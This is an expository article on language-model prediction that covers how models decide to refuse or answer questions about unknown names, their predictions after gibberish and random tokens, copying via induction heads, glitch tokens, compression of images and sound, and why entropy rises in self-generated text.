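Researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism behind such refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, and published their results in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. Given plain text without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked about him in the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

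The researchers traced the difference to features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to particular concepts. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal, so the model answers. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

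This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact, because recognising the name can suppress an appropriate refusal and lead to a confident error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough led the model to refuse.

The evidence for this circuit is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect. Factors other than knowledge also influence refusal. A later study (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2025) found that telling the model to play a child increased its "I don't know" activity on a question it could normally answer.

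Tests on other models suggest nearly the opposite order of events. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. Earlier layers increasingly favoured answering, and later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the result. On one unanswerable question, the answering token's final logit in Qwen 3.5 4B was 3.25 higher than the abstaining token's, which made it about 26 times as likely.

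On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. A small classifier that used the activity of the components involved was 12.2 points more accurate than the models' own logits at choosing between answering and abstaining. That activity therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that the models' predictions didn't fully use.

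The two studies may disagree because they used different models, methods and questions. In the Anthropic examples, the response depends on whether the model recognises a name, while Nguyen and colleagues included questions with no definite answer and questions about documents with a missing fact.

Whether a model refuses a question about an unknown name also depends on what the question asks. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented people, places and things, always taking the most likely token. For example, models placed "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and a made-up star in the constellation Scorpius.

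For each relation, such as landmark to country, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer. The better the map worked on real examples, the more often the model invented an answer for a fake subject, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a relation makes it easy for the model to produce a plausible answer even when it doesn't know the subject.

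The model still uses the relation to choose a country or a constellation, so these results don't fit a single guess that ignores the question. A separate guess for each relation fits better. But relations also differ in how concentrated their usual answers are, and Lu and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the linear map.

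## What does a model predict after gibberish, random tokens or non-text data?

If a language model's predictions ever become uniform, we would expect it to happen after a string of random characters. Unlike a normal question with an invented name in it, such a string doesn't indicate what kind of answer fits.

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, looked for this in 31,200 texts generated by seven models. Each text was about 500 tokens long, and Hryszko recorded the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. Four of the models received nonsense prompts: three instruction-tuned transformers (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and Mamba2, a 2.7-billion-parameter base state-space model. The sampling temperatures were 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3.

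The paper's measure, entropic deviation (ED), is 1 − *H*/log *V*, where *H* is the entropy of the next-token distribution and *V* is the vocabulary size. It is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 when one token has all the probability. Mamba2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an ED of 0.54 means an entropy of 5.0 nats, the same as for a uniform distribution over about 150 tokens.

| Prompt | ED, three transformers | ED, Mamba2 | Entropy, Mamba2 (nats) |
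|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.268 | 0.540 | 5.0 |
| Nonsense syllables | 0.286 | 0.535 | 5.0 |
| A request for random tokens | 0.308 | 0.665 | 3.6 |
| A neutral opening such as "The" | 0.312 | 0.659 | 3.7 |
| Empty string | 0.314 | 0.704 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary text and code | 0.338 | 0.670 | 3.6 |

None of these averages is close to uniform. Random characters made both kinds of model less certain than ordinary text did. The empty string made Mamba2 slightly more certain, perhaps because the model started a typical document.

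### Uniform, or just token frequencies?

The transformers' average ED after the nonsense and neutral prompts, about 0.30, is close to what we would expect if they had reverted completely to token frequencies. These frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the *r*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*. Over 150,000 tokens, this distribution has an ED of 0.31. Hryszko proposes this comparison for future work. But ED depends only on entropy, so it can't distinguish the distribution of token frequencies from any other with the same entropy.

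A more basic problem with the transformer scores is that the entropy they imply seems too high. An ED of 0.338 on ordinary text would mean an entropy of about 7.8 nats for Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-2 Medium, a far weaker model, averages 2.9 nats on web text.

The spread of the scores is just as odd. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.30 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.46, and only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. The transformers' standard deviation within a text averaged 0.44. Taken literally, this means they gave one token nearly all the probability at about three positions in ten and spread it almost evenly across the vocabulary at the other seven. Sampling from such distributions would produce gibberish even after a Wikipedia excerpt, which doesn't happen with these models.

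An error in recording the logits is a more likely explanation. For example, if the program stored zeros at many positions, each of those positions would have an ED of exactly 0 at any temperature. This would also explain why temperature hardly affected the transformers' scores. The paper's finding that three separately trained transformers have nearly the same ED is therefore weak evidence about their predictions.

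Mamba2's scores are more believable. Their standard deviation was only 0.15, and 3.6 nats is a plausible entropy for a small model on ordinary text. A Zipf distribution over its vocabulary would have an entropy of 7.6 nats, so on average its predictions after random characters were much more concentrated than the token frequencies. However, only the first of the 500 or so predictions in each text follows the prompt alone. The rest also follow the model's own output, and sampling at a higher temperature makes that output stranger. Mamba2's average entropy was 2.2 nats at a temperature of 0.7 and 6.1 nats at 1.3.

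A model's loss on a random string is a more direct test, because every token except the first comes after random tokens. If each token is equally likely, a uniform prediction has the lowest possible expected loss. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) report that Llama 2 7B, a chat model, scores 11.56 on random strings and 4.10 on natural prompts. They call these scores perplexities, but they are probably log losses in nats, because some of the paper's other scores are below 1 and a perplexity can't be.

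A uniform prediction over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 nats. The model's loss in the middle of a random string was 1.2 nats higher, so its predictions there were not uniform. A Zipf distribution would have a loss of about 11.8 nats on the same strings, close to the measured value. This is consistent with the model falling back on token frequencies, although many other uneven predictions would have the same loss.

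Cherepanova and Zou observe that chat models typically reply to a random string by saying that the question doesn't make sense, though they don't count how often. In a chat, the string sits inside a familiar format, and a marker after it shows that the assistant's reply comes next. The model can therefore predict how an assistant would respond, even though it can't predict how the string would continue. Its prediction at the start of the reply may be confident, for much the same reason that post-trained models often refuse questions about unknown names.

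### Copying what means nothing

A meaningless prefix can also determine the next token almost completely. Suppose a sequence of random tokens occurs twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable, so the lowest possible expected loss on it is 10.8 nats per token with GPT-2's vocabulary. A model can predict the second copy by repeating the first, so its loss there can fall almost to zero.

Transformers continue repeated sequences using induction heads, the attention heads that also make entropy neurons more active when text repeats. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains the mechanism, which doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, using the sequence "a b c a b". A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it, so the position of "c" also records that the previous token was "b". When "b" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position preceded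 by "b" and copies the token there, "c".

Researchers therefore use random tokens to identify these heads, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. The test in *What Survives the Reset* uses 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measures how much of a head's attention goes to the right token. The chance level is 0.008, and a head counts as an induction head if it scores above 0.3.

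Models can learn to copy even when training discourages this attention pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised the pattern in the training loss, and some of the models still learned to repeat random sequences. One did so by reading the information from neighbouring positions instead.

Copying by matching works well only if the match is unique. In a random string of 1,000 lowercase letters, a given three-letter sequence appears at about 0.06 other places on average, so three letters are usually enough to find the right place. In a random string of 1,000 zeros and ones, three digits match about 125 places, and it takes around 14 digits to make false matches as rare as they are with three letters. If the string is a single letter repeated 1,000 times, matching cannot show how many copies of the letter the model has already written.

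*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) had language models copy paragraphs of randomised filler text, each close to 500 tokens long. The errors looked random, except that they were tied to ambiguous tokens, which could be followed by different tokens in the same paragraph.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found the same weakness in leading post-trained models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to copy strings of two symbols that contained many repeated stretches, or turn a list of measurements into a Python list. They failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer ones was often well below 50%. In another test, the researchers repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The copies were less accurate when more of the blocks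 had no flips.

These tests count a copy as correct only if every symbol is right, which makes the models' next-token predictions look worse than they are. The chance of at least one error grows with length, as it does with stray tokens in sampling, so with a 0.1% chance of error at each step, 63% of 1,000-symbol copies will contain a mistake.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy random strings of letters almost perfectly but often write too many or too few letters when the string contains long runs of a single letter. They also prove a limit for transformers that encode a token's position only through an adjustment to the attention logits that stops changing beyond some distance. Once a token has been repeated enough times, another repetition leaves every next-token logit exactly the same, because its contribution is lost to rounding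 when the model adds up the contributions of identical tokens.

If such a model correctly predicts the last letter of a very long run, it must predict that letter again when the run should end. It then keeps writing the letter until its context window is full.

In the proof, each layer can need up to 2*ᵖ* repetitions to reach this state with *p*-bit arithmetic. For a 32-layer model with no position information, that adds up to as many as 8,192 tokens at 8 bits and about two million at 16 bits, which is far more than the strings in Wen and colleagues' tests contained. Most current models use rotary encodings, which the theorem doesn't cover. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, small transformers with rotary encodings still failed on long runs that were no longer than those in training, so rounding can't be the only reason for such errors.

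### Tokens that models barely know

Copying also depends on telling tokens apart, and most vocabularies contain some tokens, known as glitch tokens, that models can't reliably repeat. Many of them hardly ever occur in the model's training text, so training has barely adjusted their vectors.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, asked ten chat models to repeat one token at a time and measured the entropy of the prediction at the point where the token should appear. Average entropy was higher for glitch tokens than for normal ones in all ten models. Their method searches for high-entropy tokens, so if the averages include only the glitch tokens it found, they exaggerate the difference. The result also comes from a task where the unfamiliar token is the right answer.

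The effect on the text after a glitch token is much smaller. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced glitch tokens in passages of about 200 tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. Across ten post-trained models, the average loss on the next 32 tokens fell by only 3.8%, so the rest of the passage evidently remained informative. However, the paper defines glitch tokens broadly, as any that the model can't repeat, spell or count the characters of, which includes 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. Tokens that a model has hardly ever seen could have a much larger effect.

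Replacing the tokens made more difference when the answer depended on them. Five models correctly copied text containing a glitch token 39.5% of the time, and 65.7% of the time after the replacement. A model can also answer fluently about the wrong thing. One model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", but correctly described an icon library when the name contained a space. Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

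### Images and sound as text

Photographs and recordings are also far from ordinary text, but unlike random tokens, they have structure that a model could use. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can predict such data. They used arithmetic coding, which compresses data using a model's predictions. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so the size of the compressed file is about the model's total log loss in bits. A uniform prediction over the 256 possible bytes takes 8 bits per byte, which gives no compression.

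The main model was Chinchilla, a base model trained on web pages, books and code. The researchers also trained small transformers on Wikipedia alone. The images were small greyscale patches from photographs, with one byte per pixel, and the sound was recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model. Each method compressed the data in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes.

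| Method | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 100.1 |
| PNG (images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 103.2 |
| FLAC (sound) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Wikipedia-only transformer, 0.2 million parameters | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 195.5 |
| Wikipedia-only transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
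| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

The largest Chinchilla model compressed images to 48% and speech to 21% of their original size (43.4% and 16.4% according to the paper's abstract), better than the formats designed for them. Its predictions must therefore have been informative. Delétang and colleagues note that Chinchilla's training text could have contained some images or sound encoded as text, but they think this is unlikely.

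The Wikipedia-only transformers did the opposite. The larger one needed about 17 bits for each byte of an image, more than twice the 8 bits a uniform prediction needs, so it often put high probability on the wrong bytes. It was much better than the smaller one on Wikipedia but worse on everything else, whereas larger versions of Chinchilla did better on all four kinds of data. Chinchilla had both far more parameters and far more varied training text, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

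The useful information came largely from the prefix itself. For most kinds of data, compression improved quickly as a model read further into a chunk, although its parameters stayed fixed. Some of what it picked up may have been simple, such as which byte values are common in a quiet stretch of speech. Even gzip reduced the speech to 38.5% of its original size. But Chinchilla compressed the same chunks much better than gzip did, so it must have used patterns that gzip can't find.

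The random bytes are the closest test of whether predictions become uniform. No method can compress them, and the largest Chinchilla came within 1% of the best possible result. To feed bytes to the model as text, the researchers stored one bit of each byte separately and turned the other seven into one of 128 characters. A uniform prediction over those characters takes 7 bits per character, while a uniform prediction over Chinchilla's whole vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 15 bits for a character that is its own token. The largest model had apparently identified which characters were in use and spread its probability almost evenly over them, which is still an informative prediction because it rules out nearly all of the vocabulary.

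That figure is approximate because the researchers had probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which they rescaled to add up to one. A token outside the top 100 therefore has no code. This should rarely matter for text, but it could happen often with 128 equally likely characters.

Good compression didn't lead to good generated images or sound. When the researchers gave the largest Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photograph and sampled the rest, the first pixels looked plausible, but later ones got worse as errors accumulated. The models' continuations of speech fell into loops.

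## Why does entropy rise as a model continues its own text?

When a model writes a long text, its prefix soon consists mostly of its own output. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affects the entropy of the next-token distribution. Human text is about as hard to predict late in a document as early on, so a model that wrote like a human would have roughly constant entropy. In the models tested, entropy rose as the text grew.

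The researchers gave base models passages of real text, sampled more than 500 continuations without truncation, and averaged the entropy at each step. Their figures, converted to nats, are:

| Model | Training text | Log loss on human text | Entropy at step 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 4.07 | 4.53 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 3.34 | 3.55 |
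| GPT-2 | WebText | 3.17 | 4.11 |

For GPT-2, this rise is equivalent to going from 24 equally likely tokens to 61. The human text in that row came from *New York Times* articles because OpenAI had not released its own test data. The other transformer's entropy rose by only 0.21 nats, so the size of the effect varies a lot even between transformers.

### How far small errors can add up

Suppose a model's predictions on human text differ from the true distribution by an average KL divergence of ε nats per token. Over *T* tokens, the divergence between the true distribution of whole texts and the model's is ε*T*. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quantity between 0 and *B* then differs between the two distributions by at most *B* · √(2ε*T*).

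Here the quantity is the model's surprise per token. Braverman and colleagues mix a little of the uniform distribution into the model so that no probability is extremely small, which keeps *B* close to log |*V*|, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. The gap between the model's entropy and its log loss is therefore at most about

log |*V*| · √(2ε*T*).

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang shorten this bound to ε + √(ε*t*) at step *t*. With ε = 0.01 and *t* = 100, this gives about 1 nat, but it leaves out the factor for vocabulary size. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the full bound is about 15 nats. It therefore places no limit on the entropy, which can't exceed the 10.8 nats of a uniform prediction.

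Both versions give only an upper limit on how much entropy can rise, but Braverman and colleagues show that a nearly perfect model can come close to the worst case. Their example model matches the true distribution except that, at each step, it has a 1/*T* chance of switching permanently to uniformly random words. With *T* = 1,000, this adds only about 0.001 nats to the log loss on human text. Yet by step 1,000, 63% of the model's own texts will have switched. If its entropy is normally 3.2 nats and it has GPT-2's vocabulary, its average entropy at that step will be about 8 nats.

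The smoothed 5-gram model that Hewitt and colleagues sampled from failed in almost exactly this way. The problem barely affects log loss because log loss is calculated using only human-written prefixes.

### The gap in larger models

Cao and colleagues measure a model's miscalibration with entropy calibration error, the absolute difference between the model's entropy on its own text and its log loss on human text. For example, if a model's entropy averages 3.0 nats per token on its own continuations and its log loss averages 2.5 on human ones, its error is 0.5 nats per token and its entropy is too high.

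A low error doesn't mean a model is good. Braverman and colleagues point out that a unigram model's entropy doesn't rise at all, because the model ignores the prefix. Opposite failures can also cancel out in an average. If half of a model's texts were loops at 0.5 nats and the other half gibberish at 4.5, the average would be 2.5 nats, the same as on the human text in the example.

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 128 tokens of human text for up to 1,024 tokens, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The researchers used 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories from Reddit (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). For the stories and programs, the model also saw the original prompt or problem.

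Entropy kept climbing as the models continued their own text, while log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from the start of a passage to the end. Larger models predicted human text better, but on articles and stories their entropy climbed about as fast as that of smaller models. On code, it climbed more slowly in larger models.

The researchers generated text with unquantized models but computed probabilities with compressed 4-bit versions, which may have slightly distorted the measured entropy levels. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Braverman and colleagues had found the same rise in much older models.

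### One rare token

Cao and colleagues use a simplified model of rare tokens to explain why size helps so little. They assume the training text is *m* tokens drawn independently from a power law, so the *i*-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/*i*ᵃ. With a larger exponent *a*, frequencies fall faster and rare tokens make up less of the text.

The simple model stores how often each token appeared in training and generates tokens in the same proportions. If it generates a token that appeared only once, all its later predictions have *C* nats more entropy. The assumption is that the model can't learn enough from one occurrence of a token to continue sensibly after it.

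If *K* of the *m* tokens in the training text occur exactly once, each has a probability of 1/*m*, so the chance of derailing at each step is *q* = *K*/*m*. In Chen and Goodman's three-sentence corpus, for example, eight of the 15 words occur once, so *q* is 53%.

The chance of having derailed by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ, which is about *qt* as long as *qt* is small. Average entropy therefore starts at its normal level *H*₀ and rises almost in a straight line:

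*Hₜ* ≈ *H*₀ + *qtC*.

With *q* = 0.0001 and *C* = 5, entropy rises by about half a nat over 1,000 steps.

More training data reduces *q*, but how quickly depends on *a*. A token with probability *p* occurs exactly once in the training text with probability *mp*(1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻¹. This probability is tiny for common tokens, which occur many times, and for extremely rare ones, which usually don't occur at all. Most tokens that occur once therefore have a probability near 1/*m*.

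Under the power law, token probabilities fall to 1/*m* at a rank proportional to *m*^(1/*a*), so the number of tokens that occur once grows at that rate too. Dividing by *m* gives

*q* ∝ *m*^(1/*a* − 1).

If *a* is 2, a text 100 times longer contains ten times as many tokens that occur once, and *q* falls by a factor of ten. If *a* is close to 1, the number of such tokens grows almost as fast as the text, so *q* hardly falls. However much text the model is trained on, there are always new rare tokens that can lead it into errors.

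### Does the simple model predict the real ones?

Cao and colleagues estimated *a* from the 5,000 most common tokens in each dataset. They fitted a line to the logarithm of calibration error against the logarithm of model size. The slope of that line is the scaling exponent, and a more negative exponent means the error shrinks faster as models grow.

| Dataset | *a* | Predicted exponent | Fitted, Pythia and Llama 2 | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
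|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | +0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.10 means that doubling the data reduces the error by 7%. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 10¹⁰ times as much data, because (10¹⁰)^(−0.10) = 1/10. A developer who started with a trillion tokens would need 10²². With an exponent of −0.33, about 1,000 times as much data would be enough.

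The fitted exponents are less discouraging for the newer models. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. At an exponent of −0.13, this difference cuts the error roughly in half.

The simple model correctly predicts slow improvement on prose and faster improvement on code. This is limited evidence, because the three datasets provide little more than one comparison between prose and code. Any other difference between the two, such as the stricter syntax of code, could produce the same pattern. Cao and colleagues also say that confirming the relationship would take more datasets.

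The prediction for WikiText has a further problem, because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary. Over such a vocabulary, probabilities proportional to 1/*i*ᵃ can add up to one only if *a* is above 1. Taken literally, an exponent of +0.089 would make *q* grow without limit, which is impossible for a probability. At most, the prediction implies that improvement should be very slow.

The predicted exponents also describe growth in training data, while the fitted ones describe growth in model size. The comparison assumes that training data and model size grow together, but all the Pythia models trained on the same corpus. The newer families improved faster than the older ones on all three datasets, although *a* was the same for both. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models benefited from a late stage of training on better and less varied data, but most of the developers haven't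 published enough detail to check.

Nearly every token in a real model's vocabulary also appears many times in its training data. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest that the rare items are concepts, whose frequencies follow a similar power law. That is plausible, but they measured the frequencies of tokens, not concepts.

Finally, the simple model assumes that derailment is permanent and raises entropy, so it can't explain why real models sometimes fall into repetition, which lowers entropy. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) replaces the permanent switch with a gradual change, in which each improper token makes further improper tokens more likely. In simulations, entropy stays flat as the temperature rises and then increases sharply, much as it does in real language models, so a small change in temperature can have a much larger effect near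 that point than elsewhere.

### Lower entropy at a price

Lowering the temperature brings entropy back down, but it also makes the model worse at predicting human text. Suppose the true probabilities of three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model predicts them exactly. Its entropy and expected log loss are both 0.80 nats. At a temperature of 0.8, its probabilities become 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. The entropy falls to 0.68 nats, but the log loss rises to 0.82 because the lower temperature reduces the chance of sampling an unlikely token by making a correct prediction overconfident.

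Cao and colleagues found this trade-off when they lowered the temperature of the Llama and Qwen2.5 models from 1 to values between 0.8 and 0.95. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because a model with low log loss must give reasonable probability to everything people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for small and large models. This may be why people use similar truncation settings for both, even though large models are better.

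Instruction tuning had the same two effects, which helps explain how chat models can write long, coherent answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models had entropy below their log loss. That reversal is partly due to a rise in log loss, because tuning a model to answer questions makes it worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia articles and stories.

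The Llama 3 models were an exception because instruction tuning seemed to increase their calibration error, though the researchers suspect a problem with the tokenizer settings. The researchers also had no control over how developers had tuned any of the models, so the link between model size and the effect of tuning is uncertain.

### Lowering entropy without the price

Braverman and colleagues prove that a model can become entropy calibrated without increasing its log loss. They raise the probability of each whole text to the power 1 + α, rescale the results to add up to one, and choose the α that gives the lowest log loss on human text.

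This works because the slope of the log loss, as α changes, is proportional to the difference between the model's average surprise on human text and on its own text. Where the loss is lowest, the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. Since α = 0 gives the original model, the log loss at the best α can't be higher than the original model's.

The difficulty is the rescaling, which requires a sum over every possible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

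Lowering the temperature one token at a time avoids the sum but gives a different distribution, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the token-by-token distribution becomes exactly the whole-text one when one multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how likely its possible continuations are.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token B has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. If we square the token probabilities and rescale, A's probability falls to 0.31. If we instead square the probabilities of whole texts, A's single text gets 0.16 and B's ten texts get 0.0036 each, so after rescaling A's probability rises to 0.82. Adjusting whole texts therefore penalises tokens that lead to unpredictable continuations, as derailing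 tokens do.

Future-entropy scaling, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, approximates this adjustment one token at a time. It gives token *y* at step *t* a probability proportional to

exp[(1 + αₜ) · log *p*(*y*) − αₜ · *F*(*y*)],

where *F*(*y*) is the total entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses *y*.

Suppose a stray token has a probability of 1%, with 100 tokens still to come. The rest of the text would have an entropy of 600 nats if the model picks the stray token and 300 nats if it doesn't. With αₜ = 0.01, the extra 300 nats multiply the stray token's probability by exp(−3), or about 1/20, which lowers it to 0.05%. Lowering an ordinary temperature to about 0.6 would have the same effect on the stray token, but it would also sharpen every other choice.

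The procedure works backwards from the last step. At each step, it chooses the αₜ that minimizes log loss on human text, then uses continuations sampled from the adjusted model to train a predictor of future entropy.

Cao and colleagues prove that the resulting model's log loss is no higher than the original's. If each αₜ is exactly optimal and the predictors are off by at most δ nats on average, the calibration error is at most 2δ per step. They prove this by starting with a human text and replacing its tokens with generated ones, one position at a time. Each replacement changes the average surprise of the whole text by at most 2δ, so *T* replacements change it by at most 2*T*δ.

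The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm can train such accurate predictors. Cao and colleagues consider this reasonable, because neural networks fit most things well and each predictor has to output only one number. But to guarantee a calibration error below 0.2 nats per step, the predictor must be within 0.1 nats of the total entropy of the remaining tokens. For 1,000 tokens at 3 nats each, that total is 3,000 nats, so the prediction must be accurate to about one part in 30,000.

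The procedure is also impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every token in the vocabulary, or about 50 million predictors for 1,000 steps with GPT-2's vocabulary. Cao and colleagues present it only to prove that the trade-off between entropy and log loss is avoidable.

### Cheaper approximations

Braverman and colleagues tried adjusting each token's probability according to the entropy of only the next prediction, with a single α for all steps. In the Penn Treebank LSTM, generation had added the equivalent of roughly 35 equally likely choices, and this adjustment removed almost 20 of them. The proof for this version guarantees only that the entropy one step ahead is right, not the entropy of the whole text.

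Ji and colleagues look further ahead by sampling several continuations of each promising token. However, they aim to improve answers to maths, science and coding questions, so they sharpen the model's distribution without trying to preserve its log loss.

Such samplers may not reach the distribution they aim for. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examines three of them, including the one by Ji and colleagues. The likelihoods of sampled continuations can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely one dominates the average. Another sampler keeps 64 partial texts and regularly copies the best ones. When the target raised text probabilities to the fourth power, the effective number of texts fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the 64 texts shared only six distinct beginnings.

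These failures occurred with strong sharpening, but entropy calibration might need only a slight adjustment. In the example with αₜ = 0.01, a difference of 300 nats between continuations changes their weights by only 3 nats. Talwar and colleagues didn't test exponents that close to 1, so sampling could still work for calibration.

### How close does the model get to uniform?

At step 700, GPT-2's entropy averaged 4.1 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of a uniform prediction and the about 7.6 nats of one that follows typical token frequencies.

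An average could still hide some texts where the predictions had become uniform. If 12% of GPT-2's texts had reached 10.8 nats and the rest had stayed at 3.2, the average would also be 4.1. Individual texts are therefore more informative. Cao and colleagues print nine random excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's continuations of Wikipedia articles, three each from the low, middle and high parts of the entropy range:

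- The low-entropy excerpts, at 0.07 to 0.82 nats, include a list of storm names and an apparently memorised article about an episode of *The Office*.
- The middle ones, at about 2.5 nats, read mostly like ordinary encyclopedia text, with some factual and grammatical slips.
- Two of the high-entropy excerpts, at about 5 nats, consist mostly of English words that make little sense together. One describes drinks "tossed with autoimmune syrups and served on the rocks".
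- The last excerpt, at 7.6 nats, is a jumble of code fragments, web markup and stray symbols.

Even an entropy of 7.6 nats is equivalent to a uniform choice among only about 2,000 of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law, the unigram distribution over that vocabulary would have an entropy of about 8.2 nats, so the model's predictions may have come close to that distribution in this one excerpt. At 5 nats, the text no longer made sense, but it was still in English and broadly about food and drink, so the predictions were still somewhat informative.

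High entropy may even be correct after a page of jumbled markup, where little can be predicted. A model that stayed at 2.5 nats there would probably be overconfident. The earlier, unlikely tokens that produced the jumble caused the harm. Entropy calibration error can't separate the effect of those tokens from errors in the later predictions, because it compares the model's uncertainty after its own text with its loss after human text. Judging the later predictions on their own would require knowing what normally follows text that already contains such errors.

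## Why does generated text sometimes become more predictable instead?

The base models whose entropy rose were sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. With stricter sampling, entropy often falls instead, as the model repeats itself and assigns the repeated text higher and higher probability. The strictest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* compared several rules for choosing tokens on GPT-2 Large, a base model. Each generated text continued the opening of a web page for up to 200 tokens. A text counted as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. The surprise figures are converted to nats and use the model's probabilities before truncation.

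| Source of the text | Average surprise per token (nats) | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.41 | 73.7% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40, temperature 0.7 | 1.25 | 8.9% |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 1.93 | 0.8% |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.4% |
| Sampling without truncation | 3.12 | 0.2% |
| Human writers | 2.52 | 0.3% |

A better search for likely text doesn't eliminate loops. Beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at once, found slightly more probable text than greedy decoding did, but 29% of it still ended in loops. The long texts with the highest probability under GPT-2 are often repetitive. People rarely write such text, possibly because they avoid stating the obvious.

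### How repetition reinforces itself

The same paper found that most phrases tested, including random ones, become more probable each time they occur in the prefix. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect with a 750-million-parameter base model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one up to 100 times in the prefix and recorded the probability of each of its tokens at every repetition, without sampling.

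When a sentence was repeated once, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than the first time. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetitions and then levelled off. They rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely to begin with. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences, so its output is especially prone to loops.

Xu and colleagues explain the rise through copying. They didn't look inside the model, but induction heads would have this effect.

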